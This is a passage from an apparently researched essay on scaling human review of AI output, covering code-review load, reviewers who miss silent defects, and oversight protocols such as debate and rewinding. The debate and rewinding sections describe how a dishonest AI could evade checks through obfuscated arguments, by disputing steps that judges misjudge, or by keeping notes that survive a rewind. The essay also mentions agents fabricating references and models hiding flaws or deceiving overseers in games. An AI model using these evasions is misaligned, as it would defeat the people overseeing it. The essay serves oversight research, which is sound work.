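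Random inspection also saves money in theory. In the original example, the customer could inspect 10% of the work and pay 10 units for each inspected piece that passes. The service would still earn 1 on average, inspection would cost 0.1, and the customer would keep 0.9. Inspecting 1% and paying 100 would leave the customer with 0.99. Garbuz and colleagues prove that there may be no best contract, because a lower inspection rate with a larger payment is always slightly better.

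They restore one by adding a rule that inspected work can't earn more than uninspected work, but in this example the rule eliminates the whole saving. If the customer inspected 10% of the work, the service would have to earn 10 units on every piece, as in the contracting paradox, and the customer would do best to inspect everything and keep nothing.

These results are purely theoretical, and they assume the customer can buy reliable findings from the inspector at a fixed price. If the inspector is a person who nearly always sees good code, the customer also has to give that person a reason to look carefully.

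## What have experiments and workplaces shown?

Few researchers have tested these models on real reviewers. Zhu, Wang and Zhang come closest, because they ran an experiment on the research system their model describes.

### A research system with and without human gates

Zhu and colleagues had AI agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out 280 research projects from question to draft paper. In the main part, 100 runs used HLER, their research system, and 100 used an unconstrained version. Both divided the work among agents in the same way and used the same prompts for the reasoning agents they shared. In HLER, fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a researcher had to approve the work at the three gates. In the unconstrained version, the AI system wrote its own code for both tasks, and each stage led to the next without anyone's approval.

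Three experts who didn't know which version had produced a study judged by majority vote whether the question was feasible, whether the causal argument was credible, and whether the text matched the results. A run failed if the work that went forward had a critical defect on any of these points. 72% of the unconstrained runs and 16% of the HLER runs failed. Fabricated references or facts were the main fault in 21 unconstrained runs and three HLER runs.

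| Dataset | PubMed search results | Unconstrained failures | HLER failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 64% | 12% | 52 points |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 15,772 | 72% | 16% | 56 points |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 5,175 | 64% | 20% | 44 points |
| Qing-dynasty population registers | 2 | 88% | 16% | 72 points |

(Each percentage comes from 25 runs.)

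Zhu and colleagues predicted that gates would help most with data that the AI system knew least about, and used search results in PubMed, a database of medical literature, as a rough measure of familiarity. The Qing-dynasty registers fit the prediction, but among the other three datasets, the least familiar showed the smallest improvement. The improvement on the registers was about 21 points larger than the average improvement on the other datasets, with a standard error of about 12 points, so chance could explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive.

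### How much of the improvement came from people?

If the researcher at the final review gate refused to publish a flawed study, the run counted as a success. In one run, the agents estimated how a Chinese health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents. The two groups had already been diverging before the scheme began, which undermines the comparison, but early drafts understated this problem. The researcher refused to publish the study.

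This is a reasonable way to score a safeguard, but a gate that rejected every paper would have had a failure rate of zero. Experts found the causal argument inadequate in 35% of HLER runs and 69% of unconstrained runs, a smaller difference than in the failure rates. At least 19 HLER runs therefore had a weak causal argument but didn't count as failures. HLER produced at most 65 sound papers, and the unconstrained version at most 28. That is still a large improvement, but it is not known how much of the researchers' time it required.

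The main comparison also can't separate the gates from the fixed code. Zhu and colleagues tried to do that with another 80 runs on two of the datasets, 20 for each combination:

| Failure rate | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

On average, the gates lowered the failure rate by 20 percentage points and the fixed code lowered it by 30. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about zero to 40 points for the gates and from about 10 to 50 for the fixed code. More than half of the improvement may therefore have come from the fixed code, which takes no reviewer time.

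It isn't clear how the fixed code helped. In the main experiment, data processing or broken code was the main fault in only one run of each version, so the AI-written code rarely failed outright. Perhaps fixed code gave the agents more reliable results to write about.

Removing both safeguards, the gates and the fixed code, raised failures by 50 points, 10 more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone (15 and 25 points). Zhu and colleagues see this as a sign that the two safeguards reinforce each other. But the confidence interval for the extra 10 points runs from roughly −30 to 50, and they rightly treat the finding as exploratory.

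None of these runs tests the formula for splitting effort between a gate and general oversight. Zhu and colleagues didn't vary the number of candidates, their dispersion or the share of effort at the gate. The unconstrained runs don't match the model's no-gate case either. Nobody oversaw them, whereas in the model a principal without a gate puts all the available effort into general oversight. The experiment therefore compares some human attention with none, rather than different ways of dividing a fixed amount.

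### More code for each reviewer

Software teams offer better evidence of what happens as output grows. Developers usually submit code as a *pull request*, a proposed change that a colleague can review before merging it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. AI-authored pull requests grew to about 90% of the total.

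| | Early 2025 | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, while the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. People therefore reviewed more pull requests but a smaller share of the total, as one would expect of a team with too few reviewers. The gate model also predicts that people spend a growing share of their effort on reviewing, but testing that would require data on their hours.

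The company merged the same proportion of pull requests as before and undid no more of them. This is weak evidence that the code stayed as good. As He and colleagues point out, the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once review has become automated or more lenient. The number of undone changes is also a crude measure, since developers won't undo a change for a fault nobody has noticed.

Reviews can also become less thorough even when the share of work reviewed stays the same. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. From early 2024 to June 2026, humans consistently reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with AI use. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36%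 of their early-2024 level on AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% on the others.

The review-time formula predicts a similar fall for both kinds of code when reviewers run short of hours, because the best response is to shorten every review. But there are other possible explanations. Only 17% of pull requests showed traceable AI use by the end, so AI probably wrote some of the code in the comparison group. Automated reviewers may also have taken over the easy comments, or the code may have improved and needed fewer comments. The figures would be more convincing if they included the time reviewers spent reading.

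Reviewers report a heavier load. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. Developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said the load can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews.

### Does automated review relieve people?

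The survey in *Level Up!* found that developers who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. AI review may still help, because the most overloaded teams may be the first to adopt it. Some developers no longer rely on human review at all. StrongDM, a software company, tells its agents that humans must not review the code.

Automating review may also attract more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied software projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, an automatic code reviewer. Contributors opened substantially more pull requests in the first month, and those from bots became larger and more numerous. Human-written pull requests that Copilot reviewed were merged sooner. In the queueing model, the amount of arriving work doesn't depend on review speed, so the model probably overstates how much a faster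 reviewer would help.

Merge time is a poor measure of how carefully people read a change. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents studied merged faster on average than human ones, although those from four of the agents drew more comments. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests took 22% longer from start to finish. Neither study assigned tasks at random, and developers may give some agents easier tasks.

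A quick decision can also mean that nobody checked the work. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Under the review-time formula, they should get more review than core members' changes unless they are much safer, because people who know a code base less well are more likely to overlook a problem in it.

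### Why did releases rise less than coding?

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. With a 180% increase, coding activity per release was about 2.2 times what it had been before.

A shortage of reviewers is one possible reason. If it were the main one, finished changes should pile up while they wait for approval, but the company in He and colleagues' study merged the extra code. A different company could have a backlog, but this one shows that a team can respond to a shortage by reviewing less.

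The gap may also come partly from how output is measured. AI can produce more code for the same feature, and at that company the median AI-authored pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for other pull requests. Some of the added activity may be repairs to earlier AI-written code. Releases also depend on other work, such as testing, design and deciding what to build, and many firms release on a fixed schedule.

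Demand could also matter. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that downloads didn't rise to match. If users don't want more software, faster review won't make more releases worthwhile.

The gap between 180% and 30% is therefore a poor estimate of the harm from scarce review. If teams keep merging code but read it less carefully, much of the harm will appear later as faults, which release counts don't measure. A firm could separate the explanations by recording how long each finished change waits for a reviewer and how long it waits for everything else.

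### Checking without finding the fault

The models usually represent review as an amount of effort, with more effort removing more faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people use that effort. They gave each of 36 participants six short programming tasks and a coding agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a silent defect in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

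Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. Most of them did try to check the code:

| What participants did | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the automatic check | 65 of 71 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

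(They fixed two other defects without a targeted test.)

In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the example again didn't reveal the error. To find it, a participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the balance wasn't zero. More people failed to find a useful test than skipped checking, so requiring another check might not have helped much.

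Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This difference doesn't show how much a longer review would help, because participants who found a defect also spent time fixing it. The fix rate varied widely with skill and the type of fault. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, while the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. A single value for how quickly reviewers find faults, such as κ in the review-time formula, can therefore be badly wrong for a particular reviewer and task.

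Review also achieves less when reviewers find few of the faults. In Azevedo's example, reviewing everything raised reliability to 84%. If reviewers fixed only 39% of failures instead of 65%, reliability would reach 73%. That estimate may be too pessimistic for ordinary work, since Dissanayake and colleagues chose these defects so that they would pass the automatic check.

The participants usually couldn't tell when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A principal who sent a second reviewer only the cases they were unsure about would therefore have missed most of these defects.

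Participants showed some sign of checking more carefully when they expected a fault, as the models of reviewer effort assume. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people. Overall, the success rate was about the same before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

Learning about their own mistakes may have helped participants more. After three tasks, they saw which of their solutions were right, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they more often recognised what the results meant. Practice could explain some of this improvement. Still, the result suggests that planted faults could train reviewers as well as motivate them, a benefit that Yin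 and colleagues' simulations leave out.

### Faster checks and common shortcuts

Better displays can make checking faster without making it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 people. Magentic-UI is a Microsoft system that browses the web and carries out tasks for a user. In the first study, people working with the agent got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. One participant ordering a pizza with side dishes read in the agent's log that three items were in the cart and believed it, but the cart contained two.

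The second study compared ways to summarise the agent's work. People found the fewest errors when they were shown a flowchart of its steps. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, even though the agent had made a mistake in carrying out one of the steps.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using it found errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Their accuracy hardly changed, although with only 12 participants the study could have missed a moderate change. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In the economic models, a quicker check with the same accuracy is clearly beneficial, but those models don't include the possibility that greater confidence could make people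 less willing to look again.

Experienced developers have their own ways to save time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
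- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well.

Relying on passing tests doesn't protect against silent defects. The last shortcut is easier to defend than it looks, since a longer review won't reveal faults that the reviewer can't recognise. But the developer then needs another safeguard, such as a colleague who knows the subject. One developer asked two agents to do the same task and felt safer when they agreed, though both could have missed the same fault.

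These developers also tried to prevent faults. They set limits on what an agent could do, worked out a plan with it, and divided large tasks into small ones that were easier to test. They rarely watched it work. Most of the models in the earlier sections treat the quality of candidates as fixed and cover only how to review them. An hour spent on better instructions might save several hours of review, but the interviews don't show how often it does.

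### Options that arrive after screening

Review can also come too early to be useful if new candidates keep arriving after it. In *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 148 teams of three students designed products that combined two everyday objects. Each team had 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop the best, and 10 for a final check. The researchers randomly assigned the teams to different periods of access to a language model, DeepSeek V3.2. Four industry and design experts then rated every proposal without knowing which group it came from.

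| Access to the AI system | Average rating | Ideas when selection began | Proposals submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.39 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| During search | 4.88 | 19.8 | 2.9 |
| During selection | 4.52 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Throughout | 4.87 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

Teams with access to the AI system during search made about as many requests as teams with access during selection. Early access gave teams five times as many ideas to choose from, and they discarded most of them. Teams with late access added new ideas after the main comparison was over. They used 29% of their requests during selection to generate further options, compared with 11% for teams that had access throughout. The late-access teams abandoned most of their earlier ideas, and only 5% of the text they submitted came from before selection began. More of the AI system's output also went into their proposals without appearing in the team's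 chat, so other members may never have seen it.

This supports the search models' basic prediction that screening a larger pool gives a better result. Huang, Yu and colleagues calculated that choosing the best two of 20 ideas, instead of the best two of four, should raise the rating by 0.46 points if quality follows a bell curve. The observed gain was 0.49. With the Fréchet distribution and χ = 2, five times as many candidates would more than double the quality of the best one. Ratings rose far less than that, although a scale that ends at seven probably couldn't show such a large increase.

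The experiment offers little evidence of a heavy coordination burden. Teams coped with 20 competing ideas in 15 minutes and did better than teams with four. This fits the earlier objection that ideas competing for a few places need less coordination than parts of a joint product. But the researchers didn't vary the number of ideas directly or test hundreds of them, so the results can't show at what number more ideas would start to do harm.

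The disadvantage of late access to AI depends on how many proposals a company plans to use. The late teams' average rating was 0.36 points below that of the early teams. When only each team's best proposal was compared, the gap was 0.22 points, which could be chance, and the late teams' best proposals were rated 0.43 points higher than those of teams without AI. A company that will make only one product may therefore still gain from late suggestions, but one that intends to use every proposal has more reason to screen them again.

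The effect of timing is also less certain than the main result suggests. It remains statistically significant after the correction for multiple comparisons that Huang, Yu and colleagues had planned, but not after the strictest alternatives. The experiment changed the kind of help as well as its timing, because the AI system was instructed to offer many ideas during search and to refine ideas during selection. Teams also knew that the number of proposals would count a little towards their score, which gave them a reason to keep weak ones.

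Ten language models rated the same proposals. Their scores for each team correlated at 0.61 with the experts' scores, and both sets of scores showed that access to AI helped. But the models' scores showed no difference between early and late access, while the experts' scores showed a gap of 0.59 standard deviations. Machine scores can match human scores fairly well overall and still miss the difference that a principal cares about. Human ratings of a sample from each group would have revealed the problem.

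### Screeners and unfamiliar ideas

A large pool of ideas is useful only if the people screening it recognise the best ones. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that they often don't. Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2012) found that even people who say they want creative ideas tend to associate novelty with impracticality. Criscuolo and colleagues (2017) found that evaluators with heavy workloads were less likely to favour highly novel proposals. AI-generated ideas may make both problems worse, because there are more of them to read and their fluent wording can make ordinary ideas seem better than they are.

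The search models allow for random errors by reviewers, but a bias against unusual candidates does more damage when the rare successes are very large. Suppose a screener always rejects the best of ten candidates because it looks strange, and picks the second best. If the candidates' values follow a Fréchet distribution with χ = 4, the second best is worth about 74% as much as the best on average. With χ = 2, which means wider dispersion, it is worth about 49% as much. Wide dispersion therefore makes a larger search more attractive but also makes this bias more harmful, and generating more candidates won't remove the bias.

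It may help to rewrite all ideas in the same style and hide whether a person or an AI system wrote them, as De Freitas and colleagues suggest. Advice from an AI system has had mixed results. In a field experiment by Lane and colleagues (2026), recommendations to accept or reject ideas improved people's decisions when they came without reasons. With written reasons, people followed the advice more often, especially advice to reject, but their decisions were no better than without AI. They also looked less closely at the ideas themselves, and the effect was strongest in borderline cases.

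AI can also help decide which ideas people should read first. Kireyev and colleagues (2025) used data from 153 innovation contests with more than 74,000 entries. By combining AI ratings with past expert ratings, they could find every finalist while reviewing 28% fewer entries than by ranking them on average expert score. Most of the reduction came from weighting the experts' ratings differently to match the sponsors' past choices, and much less came from the AI ratings. A firm with good records of its past reviews might therefore reduce its reviewing by a fair amount before it buys any AI ratings.

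## What does this imply for overseeing AI that people cannot fully check?

*Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems reliably even when they are more capable than the people, or the weaker AI systems, that judge their work. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that people could eventually understand most of an AI system's actions, but only by spending far more time on each one than they have. He considers this problem more central than the one discussions often start from, an output so subtle that nobody could assess it. On this view, a good oversight method is one that improves judgement for each hour of human time, which is also what the review models measure.

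### Unaffordable or impossible?

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a year and its reviewers have 10,000 hours, or six minutes per action. That is far too little time for an action that takes 40 hours to judge, but the reviewers could investigate 250 such actions a year if they knew which ones to pick.

Shlegeris accepts that some actions can't be judged at any affordable cost, and that if judging one action would cost more than the whole AI project, it makes no difference whether we call it unaffordable or impossible. But he argues that developers have to oversee many actions and will never spend close to the whole budget on one, so they will reach the limit on what they can spend per action first. He also expects much of the risk to come from early powerful systems that aren't much smarter than people, and he finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would go undetected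 in a review that used the entire budget.

His reply is weaker for systems far more capable than their reviewers. It also assumes that more time leads to better judgement, which isn't always true. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most participants who missed a silent defect had tried to check the code but hadn't found a test that would reveal the defect.

If Shlegeris is right, developers may need to rethink how they use human judgements in training. The same 10,000 hours could produce 100,000 six-minute judgements or 250 very thorough ones. Larger models may learn more from each judgement, in which case a few thorough ones could be the better choice. Shlegeris also distinguishes between having too few judgements and getting them too late. An agent that has to wait for approval of a risky action loses time even if its reviewers get through all their work by the end of the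 week.

### Does better oversight mean less human review?

AI critics, which point out possible faults to a reviewer, and clearer displays both help people catch more in an hour. In the review-time formula, they raise κ. With the earlier values (an escaped error costs 20 reviewer hours), the best review time changes as follows:

| Risk of a fault | κ = 2 | κ = 4 | κ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 7 minutes | 9 minutes |
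| 10% | 42 minutes | 31 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 40% | 83 minutes | 52 minutes | 31 minutes |

When κ rises, risky outputs need less review time because reviewers find their faults sooner. Some safer outputs that previously went unreviewed now get a few minutes of review, because that catches enough errors to be worthwhile. For the earlier mix of outputs (60% with a 1% risk, 30% with 5% and 10% with 20%), doubling κ from 2 to 4 reduces total review time by only about a sixth, and most of the benefit is that fewer errors escape review.

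Decomposition, which splits a large judgement into smaller ones, makes each check quicker. When people are choosing one candidate, quicker checks make more checks worthwhile, so total hours may not fall. When every output is released, halving the time a check takes also halves the fault rate above which checking is worthwhile, say from 5% to 2.5%. Outputs with a 3% fault rate then go from no review to full review. But splitting a ten-hour check into ten one-hour checks saves no time if people still have to make all ten. Checking the parts separately can also miss faults between them, such as two sections that define the same term differently.

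Automatic checkers are the clearest case for less human review. In the earlier example, a good checker left 2% of outputs faulty, which is low enough that the formula gives zero minutes of human review. The checker with shared blind spots left 8% faulty, so each output would still need 35 minutes of review. A team that mistakes 8% for 2% will skip that review, and its expected loss per output will be 1.6 hours instead of 1.1. People therefore have to label a sample of outputs to find out which kind of checker they have.

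### Debate over a single step

Debate is meant to leave very little of the checking to humans. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, worked out how few judgements the human would need to make. One of their examples is a long legal contract in which a misplaced comma could cost millions. Having an expert read all of it would be a very expensive way to produce one training example.

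In the simplest version of their protocol:

1. The first system does the task and writes down every step, including its prediction of what a person would say wherever the task calls for human judgement.
2. The second system goes through the record and either accepts it or points to one step as wrong.
3. A person judges only that step, and the verdict decides the debate.

The number of human judgements doesn't depend on *T*, the number of steps in the task. The honest system's work grows roughly as *T*·log *T*, so arguing for the truth takes only somewhat more computing than doing the task. This holds even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

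Checking 10,000 one-minute steps would take a person 167 hours. With debate it takes about a minute, and would still take a minute if there were 10 million steps. The human review needed per output no longer grows with the output's length, but total review still grows with the number of outputs, since 1,000 debates that end in a dispute need 1,000 human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use these judgements for training. Once the system is in use, no person takes part, and its output stands unless the second system objects.

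The paper also covers judgements on which people disagree. Suppose the task is to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear flaw. The first system predicts that 75% of people would call a particular study flawed, and the second disputes this. Human raters then vote, and the first system wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%.

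The number of judgements now depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small errors. If shifting the probabilities of the human judgements by one percentage point can shift the probability of the final answer by at most *K* points, the number needed grows with K², but still not with the length of the task. That number can still be enormous. For K = 1, the published protocol estimates the raters' share to within 1/600 and uses about 20 million votes to settle one dispute. These constants are there to make the proof work, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones. The theorem shows that the number of judgements does not grow with the length of the task, but it does not show that collecting them would be practical.

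Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how much of the record a judge has to read. For a computation made of *s* elementary logical operations, the answer is at most

log₂(s) + 3 bits

For a billion operations, that is 33 bits. Thirty locate the disputed operation, and the other three are its output and two inputs. Doubling the computation's length adds one bit. This result assumes exact logical operations and debaters with unlimited computing power, so it measures how little a judge has to read rather than how hard the judgement is.

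Both results require one system to argue for the truth and be able to find the flaw in the other's case. But a dishonest system may be able to construct an argument whose flaw would take an honest opponent impossibly long to find, which researchers call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A person must also be able to judge every step correctly. If people often misjudge a certain kind of step, a dishonest system can choose to dispute a step of that kind. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras largely leave open what happens when the judge makes mistakes.

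### Questioning one system again and again

If both debaters have learned the same deception, nobody points out the bad step. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore developed protocols that use a single AI system, which doesn't have to be honest. These protocols take much more work to check than a debate does. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), Guan, Kalai and colleagues reduced that work by using developers' control over the machine the AI system runs on.

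In their protocol, the system first commits to an answer for every human judgement in the task. Software confirms that these answers lead to the claimed result, and people check a random sample of them. The task must be *robust*, meaning the correct result would stay the same even if a fraction ε of the judgements changed. If the claimed result is wrong, more than that fraction of the system's answers must be wrong, so the chance that *t* random checks all miss them is less than (1 − ε)^t.

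| Robustness (ε) | Checks needed for a 95% chance of exposing a wrong result |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |

These are the numbers from the rule of three again, and they don't depend on how many judgements the task contains.

A dishonest system could defeat this by waiting to see which answers the checker asks for and adjusting its replies. To prevent that, the checker saves the system's state just after the system commits to its answers, asks for one of them, restores the saved state, and asks for the next. The system can't remember the earlier questions, so it can't adjust its replies to be consistent with each other. The guarantee fails if the system can store notes anywhere that restoring the saved state doesn't erase.

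Guan and colleagues prove that the number of human judgements grows in proportion to 1/ε. After a one-time analysis of the computation, the checker's computing time depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε, not on the size of the computation. A false result passes at most a third of the time, and the checker can make that chance as small as they want by repeating the protocol. The proof doesn't require an honest system or limit the dishonest one's computing power.

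In the contract example, if one comma among 10,000 judgement calls can change the result, ε is below 0.01%, and people would have to check nearly everything. In a debate, one judgement could be enough, but only if an honest system finds the comma. Debate therefore suits tasks like this, where a single mistake matters, and rewinding suits tasks whose result rests on many judgements.

To test the protocol, Guan and colleagues used a small image classifier in place of the human judge. It guessed a handwritten digit from six visible pixels and was right 59% of the time. The task was to find the majority verdict over as many as 67 million sets of six pixels from the same image. The checker needed a median of about 76 of the classifier's answers whatever the size of the task, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. For the largest tasks, checking took an eighth as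 long as doing the computation directly, but producing the proof took about 60 times as long.

This confirms the arithmetic more than it demonstrates oversight. Guan and colleagues selected images with high robustness. They also note that the checker could have estimated the majority without questioning an AI system, by sampling about the same number of random answers. The protocol becomes necessary when later steps depend on earlier answers, but the experiment had no such steps.

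### When the AI system is much stronger than its overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. Language models played four games in which an overseer tries to prevent an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control. Each model received one rating as overseer and another as opponent, on the Elo scale familiar from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

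1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H the opponent's. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11.

In debate, greater general ability helped judges do better but didn't help debaters mislead them. When the task was to find a hidden flaw in a program, ability helped the opponent more than the overseer, because stronger opponents were more likely to write flaws that worked, though they were no better at hiding them.

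Engels and colleagues also studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a still stronger one. The chain succeeds only if every step succeeds. When the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they estimate that a chain with the best number of steps would succeed 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games.

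Smaller steps help only when the task favours the overseer. Suppose ratings in the game rise one for one with general ability:

| Links in the chain | Success if equally able players are evenly matched | Success if the overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

(These figures come from applying the formula to a total gap of 400 points in general ability.)

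The exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems because the models are from 2025 or earlier, general ability was measured by public votes on chatbot answers, and no people acted as overseers. But even 58% would be very low for a system that could do serious harm.

As the gap widens, the weaker overseer catches fewer faults per hour, which means a lower κ in the review models. For an output with a 10% risk and the earlier costs, review stops being worthwhile once an hour of it catches less than about 39% of faults. Below that threshold, the models' optimal amount of review is zero, which is worrying because the output is as dangerous as before. As with faults that are invisible to reviewers, the principal would need some other protection, such as limiting what the system can do.

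### When to check a long task

In a long task, an early misunderstanding can spoil everything built on it. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* considers an agent that works in *T* steps and a person who can review its work *K* times. After each review, the agent drifts away from what the person wants, and each later review takes longer because there is more to read. The paper proves that the gaps between reviews never shrink in the best schedule, so people should review often at first and then less often. If the amount to read grows quickly enough, all the reviews should come in the first few steps.

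The best times to hold three reviews over ten steps depend on how much error each revision removes and how burdensome reading is. In one example where each revision removes 80% of the error, the reviews should come after steps 1, 4 and 9. If each revision removes only 30% and reading is about three times as burdensome, they should come after steps 1, 3 and 6.

This pattern arises entirely because later reviews require more reading. Delaying the first review by a step while keeping the later gaps the same also delays the other two, so all three take longer. The paper also shows that the gaps would be nearly equal if every review took the same amount of time. The same would be true if the reviewer had to read only what was new, because the total reading would then depend only on the timing of the last review. A tool that reliably marks what has changed would therefore weaken the case for reviewing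 early.

The paper tested six schedules on 40 literature reviews and ten web pages, each built in ten steps:

| Reviews after steps | Literature review: quality (out of 10) | Literature review: text read (tokens) | Web page: quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.9 | 511 | 6.2 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.9 | 819 | 7.7 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.1 | 1,122 | 7.0 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.0 | 1,180 | 7.6 |
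| 7, 8, 9 | 5.1 | 1,797 | 6.6 |

Three reviews were clearly better than none. For the literature reviews, timing made almost no difference to quality, but the latest schedule required three and a half times as much reading as the earliest. For the web pages, reviewing after steps 1, 3 and 6 worked best, though its lead over the evenly spaced schedule could be due to chance. Language models played the human reviewers and the judges, so the experiment can't show how quickly people would read or how useful their comments would be.

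These schedules are meant to steer an agent towards what someone wants, not to keep faults out of the finished work. In a ten-step task, a schedule with its last review at step 6 leaves the final four steps unreviewed. The paper suggests setting the last review at the end of the task, which makes sense whenever a late mistake could cause harm.

Sometimes the whole output is too long for people to judge. *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) assumes that people can give feedback only on pieces below a certain size. The AI system divides its task into subgoals and learns both which subgoals to choose and how to carry them out. If people can give each piece a numerical score, those scores are enough to shrink the system's average shortfall from the best possible behaviour towards zero. If people can only say which of two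 pieces is better, the system also needs feedback on its overall plan. For instance, people can pick the better version of each paragraph in a long report without learning whether the outline is good. Splitting a task into pieces can therefore keep each check short and still leave a need for someone to judge the whole.

### 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. They came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, and each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Major results in mathematics usually need months or years of expert review, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Even at one working week per manuscript, one specialist would need about 16 years to read them all.

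Mathematics has an unusually good automatic checker in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs that a computer can check step by step. Lean applies fixed logical rules and plausible wording doesn't affect its result, so it doesn't share the generator's errors in the way a second language model might. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

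A Lean proof also removes the problem of selective reporting, at least for correctness. Three favourable statistical tests meant little after 100 attempts, but a proof that passes Lean's check is valid however many attempts failed before it. Selective reporting is still a problem for a proof that has only been judged convincing, because each extra attempt gives the model another chance to produce a wrong argument that looks right.

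People still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians care about. If the same AI model writes both the proof and the formal statement, it can make the same mistake in both, and Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Checking the statement and its definitions should usually take much less time than checking the whole proof. In the models of review, this saving in time makes many more results worth reviewing.

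Lean can't establish whether a result is new, important or properly credited either. For example, OpenAI said its model had formalised in Lean all ten arguments from its earlier release in August, according to a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. But Scientific American reports that experts who read the paper closely found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without proper citation.

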